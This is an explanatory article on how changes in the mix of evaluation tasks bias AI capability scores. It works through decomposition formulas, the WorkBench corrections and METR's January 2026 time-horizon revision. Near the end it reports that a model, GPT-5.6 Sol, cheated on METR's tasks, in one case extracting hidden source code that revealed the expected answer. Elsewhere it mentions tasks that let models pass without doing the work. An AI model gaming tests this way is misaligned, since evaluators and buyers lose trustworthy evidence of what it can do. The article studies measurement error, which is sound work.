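# Sampling bias in capability estimates when the mix of evaluation tasks changes

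## How can a capability score change when the system has not?

A capability score summarises how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a certain kind of work, usually as the percentage of a set of tasks that it completes. Developers publish these scores when they release a system, buyers and governments consult them, and researchers use them to track trends. The set of tasks, called a benchmark or test suite, may contain a few dozen programming jobs or many thousands of exam questions. Whatever its size, it is a sample, and people mainly use the score to judge how well the system would do on the wider body of work that the tasks represent.

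A score depends on both the system and the tasks. If two systems are tested on the same suite, a difference in score suggests a difference between the systems. But evaluators change their suites when they retire questions that have become too easy, commission longer ones, switch suppliers, or use whatever users asked that month. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, has changed the suite behind its estimates. Such a change can shift the score of an unchanged system or hide a real change in capability. This kind of error is called sampling bias, which means that the tasks in the sample differ systematically from the tasks the conclusion is about.

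Students of the same ability should get the same results "regardless of the specific items each student takes", according to Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, part of a technical report on American school tests. A plain percentage of tasks completed does not guarantee that consistency.

### The score as a weighted average

The *target population* is the full set of tasks, with their proportions, that evaluators want the score to represent, such as every programming job a firm would give the system in a year. The *source* is where the tasks actually come from, such as a contractor who writes them or a log of user requests. The *sample* is the set of tasks that evaluators took from the source and ran. Analysts sort tasks by features such as length or topic into *strata* (singular *stratum*), groups that they treat as one kind. The *task mix* of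 a sample or population is the share of each stratum in it.

The source population, from which a test's questions are drawn, is easy to confuse with the target population, the work that people care about. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions, whose average the score then estimates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a finer distinction in *New Report*, a web page introducing the technical report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. But that universe presumably has the same mix of questions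 as the benchmark, which need not match the mix in the target population.

They can be a long way off. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) puts 54 benchmarks, with 839,000 questions between them, under one scheme of labels. Chatbot Arena (a site where users vote between two systems' answers), MixEval and MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam) all serve as gauges of general ability. Yet humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena and more than half in each of the other two. The Korean counterpart of MMLU consists of 76.1% science and technology questions, where the English original leans towards the humanities, so that a model's lower score in Korean may have little to do with Korean. (A language model assigned the labels, and its subject labels were right about 87% of the time in a validation set.)

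The dependence of the score on the mix is simple arithmetic. Number the strata k = 1, 2, and so on. Let wₖ be the share of the sample that falls in stratum k, and pₖ the system's success rate there. The number of successes in a stratum, divided by the size of the whole sample, is wₖ × pₖ, so the overall score S is

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

where Σ means a sum over all the strata. This is an identity and involves no assumption about the system or the tasks. Anything that alters the shares alters S, unless the success rates happen to be equal.

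Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. The first measurement uses a sample of 70% short tasks and 30% long ones, and the second uses 40% short and 60% long.

| Measurement | Share short | Share long | Success on short | Success on long | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Second, same system | 40% | 60% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Second, improved system | 40% | 60% | 88% | 38% | 58% |

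In the second row, the system performs as well as before on both kinds of task, but its overall score has dropped by 15 points. In the third row, it has gained 8 points on both kinds of task, but its overall score is still 7 points lower than at the first measurement. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the system had become less capable.

A change in the task mix can hide real progress or raise a score without any. If the share of short tasks had fallen from 70% to 54%, the improved system would have scored 65% again, hiding eight points of real progress. If the share had risen to 90%, the old system would have scored 75% without improving. With two kinds of task, the size of the shift is the change in share multiplied by the gap between the success rates, here 0.3 × 50 = 15 points. The mix therefore matters most when the kinds of task differ most in difficulty.

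Real gaps are often smaller than the one in the invented example. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* measured the effect of the mix alone by testing 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on sets of 1,000 questions composed in four ways: at random, by subject strata, and with the subject shares of MixEval and of Chatbot Arena. Over 100 repetitions, the same model's accuracy differed between the four mixes by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean, with a maximum of 7.25. A model's distribution of ranks also differed significantly in somewhat more than half of the comparisons between two mixes.

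### Splitting a change into two parts

Demographers met the same problem in death rates. A town full of pensioners has a higher crude death rate than a garrison town, even if it is a healthier place to live, because the crude rate is an average of the rates at each age, weighted by the population's age structure. In 1844 the actuary Neison objected to comparisons between districts that ignored age structure. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes this history. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two crude rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates at each age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out her formula and its relation to a later method from economics.

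The derivation takes two lines. Write w and p for a stratum's share and success rate at the first measurement, and w′ and p′ for the same quantities at the second. The stratum's contribution to the score goes from wp to w′p′, like the area of a rectangle whose two sides both change. That change in area equals

w′p′ − wp = (w′ − w) × (p + p′)/2 + (p′ − p) × (w + w′)/2

as one can check by multiplying out the right-hand side, where the mixed terms w′p and wp′ cancel. Adding up over all strata gives

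S′ − S = Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ) × (pₖ + p′ₖ)/2 + Σ (p′ₖ − pₖ) × (wₖ + w′ₖ)/2

The first sum is the *mix effect*, the part of the change that comes from changed shares. The second is the *performance effect*, the part that comes from changed success within the strata. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) places Kitagawa's split in a large family of formulas, from demography to thermodynamics, that apply the product rule, which splits the change in a product into the parts due to each factor, with the other held fixed.

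To get the mix effect, multiply each group's change in share by its average success rate. Short tasks lost 30 points of share at an average success rate of 84%, which contributes −0.3 × 84 = −25.2 points. Long tasks gained 30 points of share at an average success rate of 34%, which contributes +10.2, so the mix effect is −15. The performance effect is each group's 8-point gain in success rate multiplied by its average share, or 8 × 0.55 for short tasks plus 8 × 0.45 for long ones, which comes to +8. Together the two effects account for the 7-point fall in the headline score. As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out for Kitagawa's method in general, the calculation requires only the shares and the success rates, so an outsider can do it from a published breakdown without access to the individual results.

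Kitagawa's method uses averages because a two-part split otherwise depends on which side serves as the reference, a point that *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) takes from the older literature. One could measure the change in mix at the old success rates and the change in performance at the new shares, as *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) does for prediction models in use, or do the reverse. Both choices give the same result in the worked example because both strata improved by the same amount. Suppose instead that the system had gained 16 points on long tasks and none on short ones. The second score would be 59.6%, a fall of 5.4 points. With old success rates and new shares, the mix contributes −15 points and performance +9.6. With new success rates and old shares, the contributions are −10.2 and +4.8. Kitagawa's averages are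 halfway between, at −12.6 and +7.2.

The disputed 4.8 points exist only because the system improved at the kind of task that became more common, and there is no way to calculate whether they belong to the improvement or to the change in task mix. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version that reports them separately as an interaction. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of how far jobs are exposed to AI, uses the three-part version for its main results and the averaged one as a check. This seems sensible, because readers ought to know about the interaction when it is large enough for the choice of version to matter.

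A decomposition can also show that a change in the mix had almost no effect on the headline figure. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) tracks how many benchmarks use a language model to do the scoring. That figure rose by 7.96 points between 2024 and 2025, with changed composition accounting for 0.05 points and change within the groups for 7.91. The figure describes benchmarks, so it isn't evidence about capability.

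The formula requires a success rate in every stratum at both dates. If the second sample contains day-long tasks and the first had none, the old success rate on day-long tasks is missing. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, treat the equivalent problem for a model that predicts employment from census data, with an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. They construct a shared population that gives weight to the kinds of people common in both states, and compare the two states' success rates only on that population. They split the rest of the change in accuracy into two terms, one for the shift from West Virginia's population to the shared one and one for the shift from the shared population to Maryland's. The second term includes poor performance on kinds of people the model had seldom or never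 seen. The same method would work for task suites, but the comparison of performance would cover only the tasks that both suites contain. To include the new tasks, someone has to run the old system on them, if it is still available.

Whether the mix effect is an error depends on the target population. If the firm in the earlier example still assigns 70% short tasks, the score of 50% is wrong for its purposes by 15 points. If its staff now give the system longer work, 50% is the correct estimate of how often the system succeeds, though still a poor measure of whether it has got worse. Statisticians know this ambiguity from Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group vanishes or reverses in the pooled figures. Keiding and Clayton recall that Simpson, in 1951, interpreted one table of numbers in two ways, and that the table alone could not determine whether to use the grouped or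 the pooled figures. The figures within each group are the right ones if the table describes a medical trial with patients divided by sex, but the pooled figures are right if it describes a pack of playing cards divided into clean ones and those that a baby had dirtied.

### Three ways for tasks to drift

*Task drift* is a change over time in the tasks sampled. The drift described so far changes only each stratum's share of the tasks. This form is the easiest to handle because anyone who has labelled the tasks can see it, and averaging the stratum scores with fixed target shares as weights removes it under certain conditions.

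Tasks can also become harder or easier within a stratum. Suppose "long" tasks are those that take a skilled human two to eight hours. If most long tasks in the first sample take two or three hours and most in the second take seven or eight, the same system's success rate on long tasks may fall from 30% to 22%. With the mix still at 70/30, its score falls from 65% to 62.6%. Kitagawa's formula then gives a mix effect of zero and a performance effect of −2.4 points, which attributes the decline to the system even though only the tasks changed. With finer strata (two to four hours and four to eight), most of the same decline would have appeared as a mix effect, so the split between the two effects depends on how the analyst draws the strata.

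The choice of strata can reverse a conclusion. Keiding and Clayton reproduce an 1882 calculation by the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard, whose data included 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. Based on national death rates by age, the expected number was 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. It looked healthy when Westergaard used separate rates for the capital, the provincial towns and the countryside, because the expected number rose to 392. Doctors lived disproportionately in towns, where people died sooner. Westergaard advised subdividing until further subdivision no longer changed the result, but this requires a large dataset, such as Denmark's population registers. If 1,000 test questions were spread evenly over the 64 subject subcategories of *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, each would hold only about 16, and one lucky answer would move a subcategory's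 success rate by about 6 points.

Difficulty labels also don't guarantee that a new batch of questions is as hard as the last. NIST researchers estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, was for 22 language models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. A supplier could therefore deliver the agreed number of "hard" questions without noticing that the new batch was harder for models.

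The remaining form is *selection*, in which a task's chance of being sampled depends on how well the system is likely to do on it. Users stop bringing a system the jobs it fails at, and test designers throw out questions that current systems answer easily. Suppose the system would succeed on 30 out of 100 long tasks in the target population. If all 30 successes reach the sample but only half of the 70 failures do, the observed success rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%. If half the successes and all the failures reach it, the rate is 15 out of 85, or 18%. The system and the population have not changed in either case. Here too the difference appears in the formula as a performance effect, and finer strata help only if they capture whatever the users or designers were responding to.

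Selection also distorts trends, even when its strength stays constant. If only half of the failures still reach the sample while the true success rate on short tasks rises from 80% to 88%, the observed rate rises from 88.9% to 93.6%, so a gain of 8 points appears as a gain of less than 5.

### Why the margin of error does not cover this

Careful evaluators publish a margin of error with a score, but it does not account for drift in the task mix. Miller gives the usual formula. The standard error is the typical distance between the average of a random sample and the average of the population it came from. For tasks that a system either completes or fails, it is √(S(1 − S)/n), where S is the score and n is the number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. With 1,000 tasks in each measurement, the first score is 65% ± 3.0 and the second,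 for the unchanged system, is 50% ± 3.1. The difference of −15 points has an interval from about −19 to −11. Because this interval excludes zero, an analyst using the ordinary standard would find strong evidence of a decline, even though the system did not change.

Many evaluators obtain the interval by bootstrapping instead. They draw 1,000 tasks at random from their 1,000, putting each back after drawing it, and compute the score. They repeat this many times and look at the spread. Because 40% of the tasks in the pool are short, about 40% of the tasks in each sample are short too. Evaluators therefore cannot learn from resampling that the earlier pool had 70% short tasks, that last year's long tasks were shorter, or that some tasks never reached the pool because the system would have failed them. Resampling measures only how much the score would vary if the evaluators drew again from the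 same source.

The interval does allow for random variation in the task mix. In random draws of 1,000 tasks from a source with 70% short tasks, the share of short tasks has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, which adds about 0.7 points of noise to the score. A 30-point shift in the mix is about 20 times that standard deviation.

Collecting more tasks barely reduces the error, and it makes the analyst more confident in a spurious decline. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. According to Miller's analysis, the variance has two components, the variation between questions and the variation between repeated answers to one question. Both shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of questions, but the bias does not depend on n. With 1,000 tasks, the typical error of the second measurement, as an estimate for the 70/30 target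 population, is √(15² + 1.6²), or 15.1 points. With 10,000 tasks, it is 15.0 points, and the interval around the spurious decline narrows to between −16.4 and −13.6.

Better formulas for the interval do not fix this problem either. Miller shows that when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, the simple standard error can be far too small. On DROP, a reading test, the corrected figure was three times the naive one. The correction widens the interval but does not move its centre. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, add that the same people or process usually produce all of a benchmark's questions. The questions therefore share a style and are not independent draws even from the possible phrasings of one question. A thousand more questions from the same source would share that style too.

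The most effective remedy in Miller's paper for noise from the choice of questions is to compare two systems question by question on the same test, which cancels much of that noise. Task drift rules out this comparison when it would be most useful. Miller also allows comparisons between systems that answered different random subsets of one test, with a wider interval, but two suites from different years are not random subsets of one test.

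### Leaks, tools and scoring

Some other changes have the same effect on the score even when the tasks stay the same. When test answers leak into a model's training data, the model can recall what it previously had to work out, and its score overstates how well it would do on new tasks of the same kind. When evaluators change the prompt or the tools around the model, they measure a different system on the same tasks. When they change the scoring, the same attempt may count as a failure one year and a success the next.

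In practice these causes occur together. WorkBench is a simulated office with 690 tasks involving email, calendars and customer records. The best agent in 2024, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 43% of them, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that between the two dates the harness (the software that passes the model's instructions to its tools) had changed, the tasks and answers had been on a public website for two years, and the benchmark's makers had corrected errors in the answer key, the wording and the grading. Some corrections changed the tasks as well as the scoring. For instance, one type of request had been impossible to fulfil because a search tool returned at most five results.

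To isolate the effect of the corrections, Styles and Miller scored the same GPT-4 model on both versions of the benchmark. Its score rose from 49% to 57%, so the eight-point gain came from the benchmark. The corrections changed the wording or answers of 56 tasks, or 8% of the total. Including changes to what passes as correct, the share is about 14%. This comparison was possible only because GPT-4 was still available to run. Styles and Miller could not isolate the effect of the possible leak because they had kept no secret tasks for comparison, and they advise treating the rise since 2024 as an upper bound on real progress.

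## What happened to METR's time horizons when the tasks changed?

In January 2026 METR changed the tasks it uses to estimate *time horizons*, its best-known measurement, and re-estimated 14 models that it had already measured with the old tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of a person's work, which models usually finish much faster.

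When METR revised its tasks, its time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The calculation accounts for the length of each task, so a time horizon should still be less sensitive to the task mix than a percentage score.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

To set each task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR scores every run as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a graded result, such as the speed of a program, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

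For each model, METR then fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of a task and p is the model's probability of completing it. The fitting procedure chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The other number, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, which means that what matters is the ratio between two lengths. Going from 10 to 20 minutes costs a model as much, on this scale, as going from 10 to 20 hours.

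Under the formula, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It scores 50% on a suite with equal numbers of each, and 38% if the share of four-hour tasks rises to 70%. The fitted horizon is still 60 minutes, because the success rate at each length hasn't changed. In effect, METR stratifies by task length, so changing the shares of short and long tasks does not distort the horizon as long as the curve has the right shape.

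Replacing tasks with others of the same length can still change the horizon. Suppose the new four-hour tasks are harder for the model, and it completes 11% of them instead of 20%. The best-fitting curve now has a β of 1.25 and a horizon of about 45 minutes, although the model is the same and the tasks take people as long as before.

The curve also does not have quite the right shape. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and the fitting procedure can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR describes an analyst changing every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one, because the curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line sooner. The short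 tasks in the suite therefore affect the horizon even of a model whose limits are at tasks many hours long.

Many tasks come in families of similar jobs. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

### Where the short and long tasks come from

The tasks come from three collections. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. HCAST is a varied set of software tasks, from simple research on Wikipedia to speeding up a trading program. RE-Bench contains difficult research engineering problems in machine learning. The lengths in this table come from the 2025 paper.

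| Source | Tasks in version 1.0 | Tasks in version 1.1 | Human time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours |
| Total | 170 | 228 | |

The longest SWAA task is shorter than the shortest HCAST task. Tasks longer than one minute therefore come from a different collection than shorter ones, and they require many steps instead of one. Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates at this boundary. Because the collections do not overlap in length, nobody can tell from these data how much of the jump is due to length and how much to the kind of task.

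The collections do overlap among the longest tasks, but a few tasks from one collection can still dominate. Version 1.0 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. If these included all seven RE-Bench tasks, as their fixed length implies, RE-Bench made up half of the group. In version 1.1, it makes up five of the 31 tasks in that range.

Changing the tasks can have a large effect on a single model's horizon. METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of version 1.1 and include all five from RE-Bench. Most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Because the tasks are public, Opus 4.6 could have been trained on them,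 but Anthropic told METR that it had not been, and METR points out that the model is generally strong at optimisation problems, the kind RE-Bench contains. If that is right, the model had become better at one kind of work, and because all the tasks of that kind are eight hours long, METR's method counted the improvement as an ability to do longer work.

### The January 2026 revision

METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and updated 53, which implies that about 102 of the original tasks were unchanged. Of the updated tasks, 27 received a new definition, 13 a new estimate of human time, and 13 both. Most of the tasks that METR removed or rewrote were confusing, had scoring errors, or allowed a model to pass without doing the work. METR had left the added tasks out of the first version, but they had since passed its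 quality checks.

The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made METR's estimates for the strongest models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the 14 before, and researchers had estimated the rest. According to METR's March note, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled as eight hours could easily take people two. The longest labels are also the most likely to be overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data usually are, and this tends to inflate the horizons of the best models.

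METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed substantial changes to the software around them, and some were too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend. The table shows the change for seven of the 14, in order of release, with horizons in minutes. OpenAI developed the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic developed the Claude models.

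| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR published these figures in January. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, even though the tasks, runs and models had not changed.

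### A steeper trend

METR summarises progress by plotting the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line, whose slope gives a doubling time. Under the new suite, the horizons of the oldest models in the table fell and those of the newer ones rose, which made the line steeper and the doubling time shorter. If every horizon had changed by the same percentage, the line would have shifted up or down and the doubling time would have stayed the same.

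Comparing two models shows how much the change of tasks steepened the trend. With version 1.0, the horizon of Opus 4.5 was 34 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, or 5.1 doublings. With version 1.1, it was 89 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. The time between the two models' releases is fixed, so the estimated pace of growth rose by 27%. Most of the extra 1.4 doublings come from a lower estimate for GPT-4, and only about a tenth from a higher estimate for Opus 4.5.

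The full trend changed by nearly as much. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The first change means that estimated growth is 26% faster, because the growth rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time and 165 divided by 131 is 1.26. METR describes this change as 20% more rapid progress, which is close to the 21% reduction in doubling time. Compounded over a year, horizons grow 4.6-fold at a doubling time of 165 days and 6.9-fold at 131 days. For models released since 2024, yearly growth is about 10-fold on the old suite and 17-fold on the new one.

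Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it used the old estimates for those models in both trends. With these early estimates unchanged, the lower GPT-4 estimates and higher recent ones make progress look slower at first and faster afterwards. METR notes that the new trend line fits slightly less well.

The online essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* treats the faster estimate of progress as the most relevant part of the update. If version 1.1 represents software work better than version 1.0 did, then progress since 2023 has been faster than people thought. But the revision is not evidence that progress sped up in January 2026, because METR re-estimated models that were already out. The two trends also rest on different sets of models (17 frontier models in version 1.0 and 11 in version 1.1),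 so part of the difference may not come from the change in tasks.

### Separating the software from the tasks

METR changed its software at the same time as its tasks, and either change could have shifted the horizons. It had run version 1.0 on Vivaria, a system it built in 2023, and it moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To find out which change had shifted the horizons, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, and three of them on the new tasks with both systems. For those three, there are figures for every combination of tasks and software, again in minutes.

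| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% on Vivaria and 53% on Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. To get from the first column to the last, we can change either the tasks or the software first. Averaging the effects over both orders, as Kitagawa did for death rates but with ratios instead of differences, attributes a rise of about 37% to the tasks and a fall of about 8% to the software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed.

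The cause of GPT-4o's drop is less clear. Its horizon falls by about a third when either the tasks or the software changes, and only a little more when both change. The same averaging attributes roughly half of the fall to each. This is weak evidence because the figures are rounded and the intervals extend several minutes on either side, but it is an exception to METR's general conclusion that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks, and it suspects that they were sensitive to the prompts and tools that each system supplied.

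The estimated time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the oldest model in the earlier table, fell by 35%. This drop must come from the tasks and from chance variation between runs. The software cannot explain it, because METR ran the model on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

### METR's explanation and its confidence interval

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty" because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall, and accepts that it is now estimating a slightly different quantity as a result.

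The pattern of the shifts fits that explanation. A model's horizon depends heavily on the tasks near the point where it starts to fail, which are tasks of a few minutes for GPT-4 and a few hours for GPT-5. If the added and rewritten tasks of a few minutes were harder for models than the old ones of the same length, and those of a few hours were easier, weak models' horizons would fall and strong models' would rise. Revised human times could also have contributed. When METR relabels a four-hour task as eight hours, models that pass it get a longer horizon even though their performance hasn't changed.

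Kwa and colleagues had been more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one horizon. They noted that tasks of the same human length vary widely in difficulty for models, so an easy or hard batch raises or lowers the estimates for all models together. This argument works if a batch is easy or hard throughout, but the January revision seems to have been harder at one end and easier at the other, and that kind of error biases the slope.

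METR also observes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval. For models since 2023, the new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but the old estimate of 165 days is just outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days. Neither comparison is a good test because, as METR notes, the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. Estimates from overlapping samples should agree more closely than estimates from separate ones, so a difference that would be unremarkable between independent suites may still be a sign of drift here.

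The change of tasks also affected the trend more than doubts about how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to account for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and task lengths that researchers had guessed. Individual horizons were sensitive to these corrections (including failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28 to 47%), but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

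### How many tasks does the trend rest on?

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, had already pointed out how few tasks supported some of the estimates. It counts only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the first suite, the range in which the best models of 2025 had their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and on none of the six that take two to four. The essay suggests that the model may have failed those six because most were cybersecurity contests, and developers were cautious about training models for such work. If so, a weakness in one topic appeared on the curve as a limit on task length.

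The essay makes two other criticisms. HCAST's documentation describes what each task is about, so a developer could train on similar tasks, even unintentionally, and lengthen its model's horizon. The essay also recovers the same exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, which suggests to its author that the horizon adds little to a percentage score.

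A METR employee, commenting on the essay in a personal capacity, showed that the exponential trend does not depend on the logistic curve, since a quite different curve also produced an exponential trend. The employee thinks the trend arises because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and found wider intervals but a similar trend.

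These replies answer the objection to the curve, but the horizon still depends on the tasks, and if anything the replies make that easier to see. If the tasks are evenly spread in this way, a model that passes 70% of them has a horizon near the length of the task 70% of the way up the list, ordered by length. At the top of the list, small differences in score correspond to large differences in task length. One commenter noted that Opus 4.5 scored 75% overall and GPT-5 scored 70%, but Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon. Five percentage points on a 170-task suite amount to eight or nine tasks, before weighting.

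METR largely concedes the point about thin coverage. Nine months after the original paper, it published a note on the method's limits by one of the paper's main authors. The author had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5, which METR had put at 4 hours 49 minutes, was three and a half hours or six and a half. The author also wrote that METR tends to create tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in a year or two, which leaves room for selection bias, and that METR has never precisely defined the set of tasks its suite samples. In the author's view, the important result is the long-run trend, which spans task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000, so a twofold error in one horizon matters little. This is a good defence of the claim that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but it gives much less support to claims about the pace over the last year or two,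 when the range is narrower and most of the long tasks have no measured human time.

### How much could the mix matter?

The January revision replaced software tasks with other software tasks. METR has also applied its method to other kinds of work, and the results indicate how far a horizon could move if the mix of subjects changed. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, in which the model operates a screen as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR attributes the gap partly to the models' poor perception. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, reports similar exponential trends in the other domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

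Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon on software tasks and a 2.4-minute horizon, 50 times shorter, on computer-use tasks, with β equal to 1 for both. If one task in five at every length becomes a computer-use task, the length at which the model succeeds half the time drops from 120 minutes to about 74. This drop is larger than most of the changes in the January table, and it would not show up in a suite's published distribution of task lengths.

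Even within software, the choice of tasks affects the trend. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair jobs from large open-source projects, and found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models of the same period on their own suite. They suspect that the human times for the easier repairs are too short, because they assume an engineer who already knows the code.

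Work inside AI companies is even less like METR's tasks. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October agents succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, although task length may also differ between kinds. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such company data with extrapolations from METR's results. It finds that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google.

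The mix of tasks doesn't account for all of that gap. Naam's METR-based figures are projections from a general capability index, and the two sets of human times probably measure different things. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some repair jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If company researchers estimate how long a job would take someone who knows the project, their figure will be much shorter than the time METR's suite would give for the same job. A 5- to 18-fold difference in human times would account for most of Naam's gap and leave a difference of roughly two- to eightfold.

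### The end of the scale

Even the enlarged suite contained few tasks that the best models could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, and that none in version 1.1 takes longer than 30 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to pin down the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the success curve and on a handful of long tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

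A month later, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite, and the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs in which the model cheated. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess.

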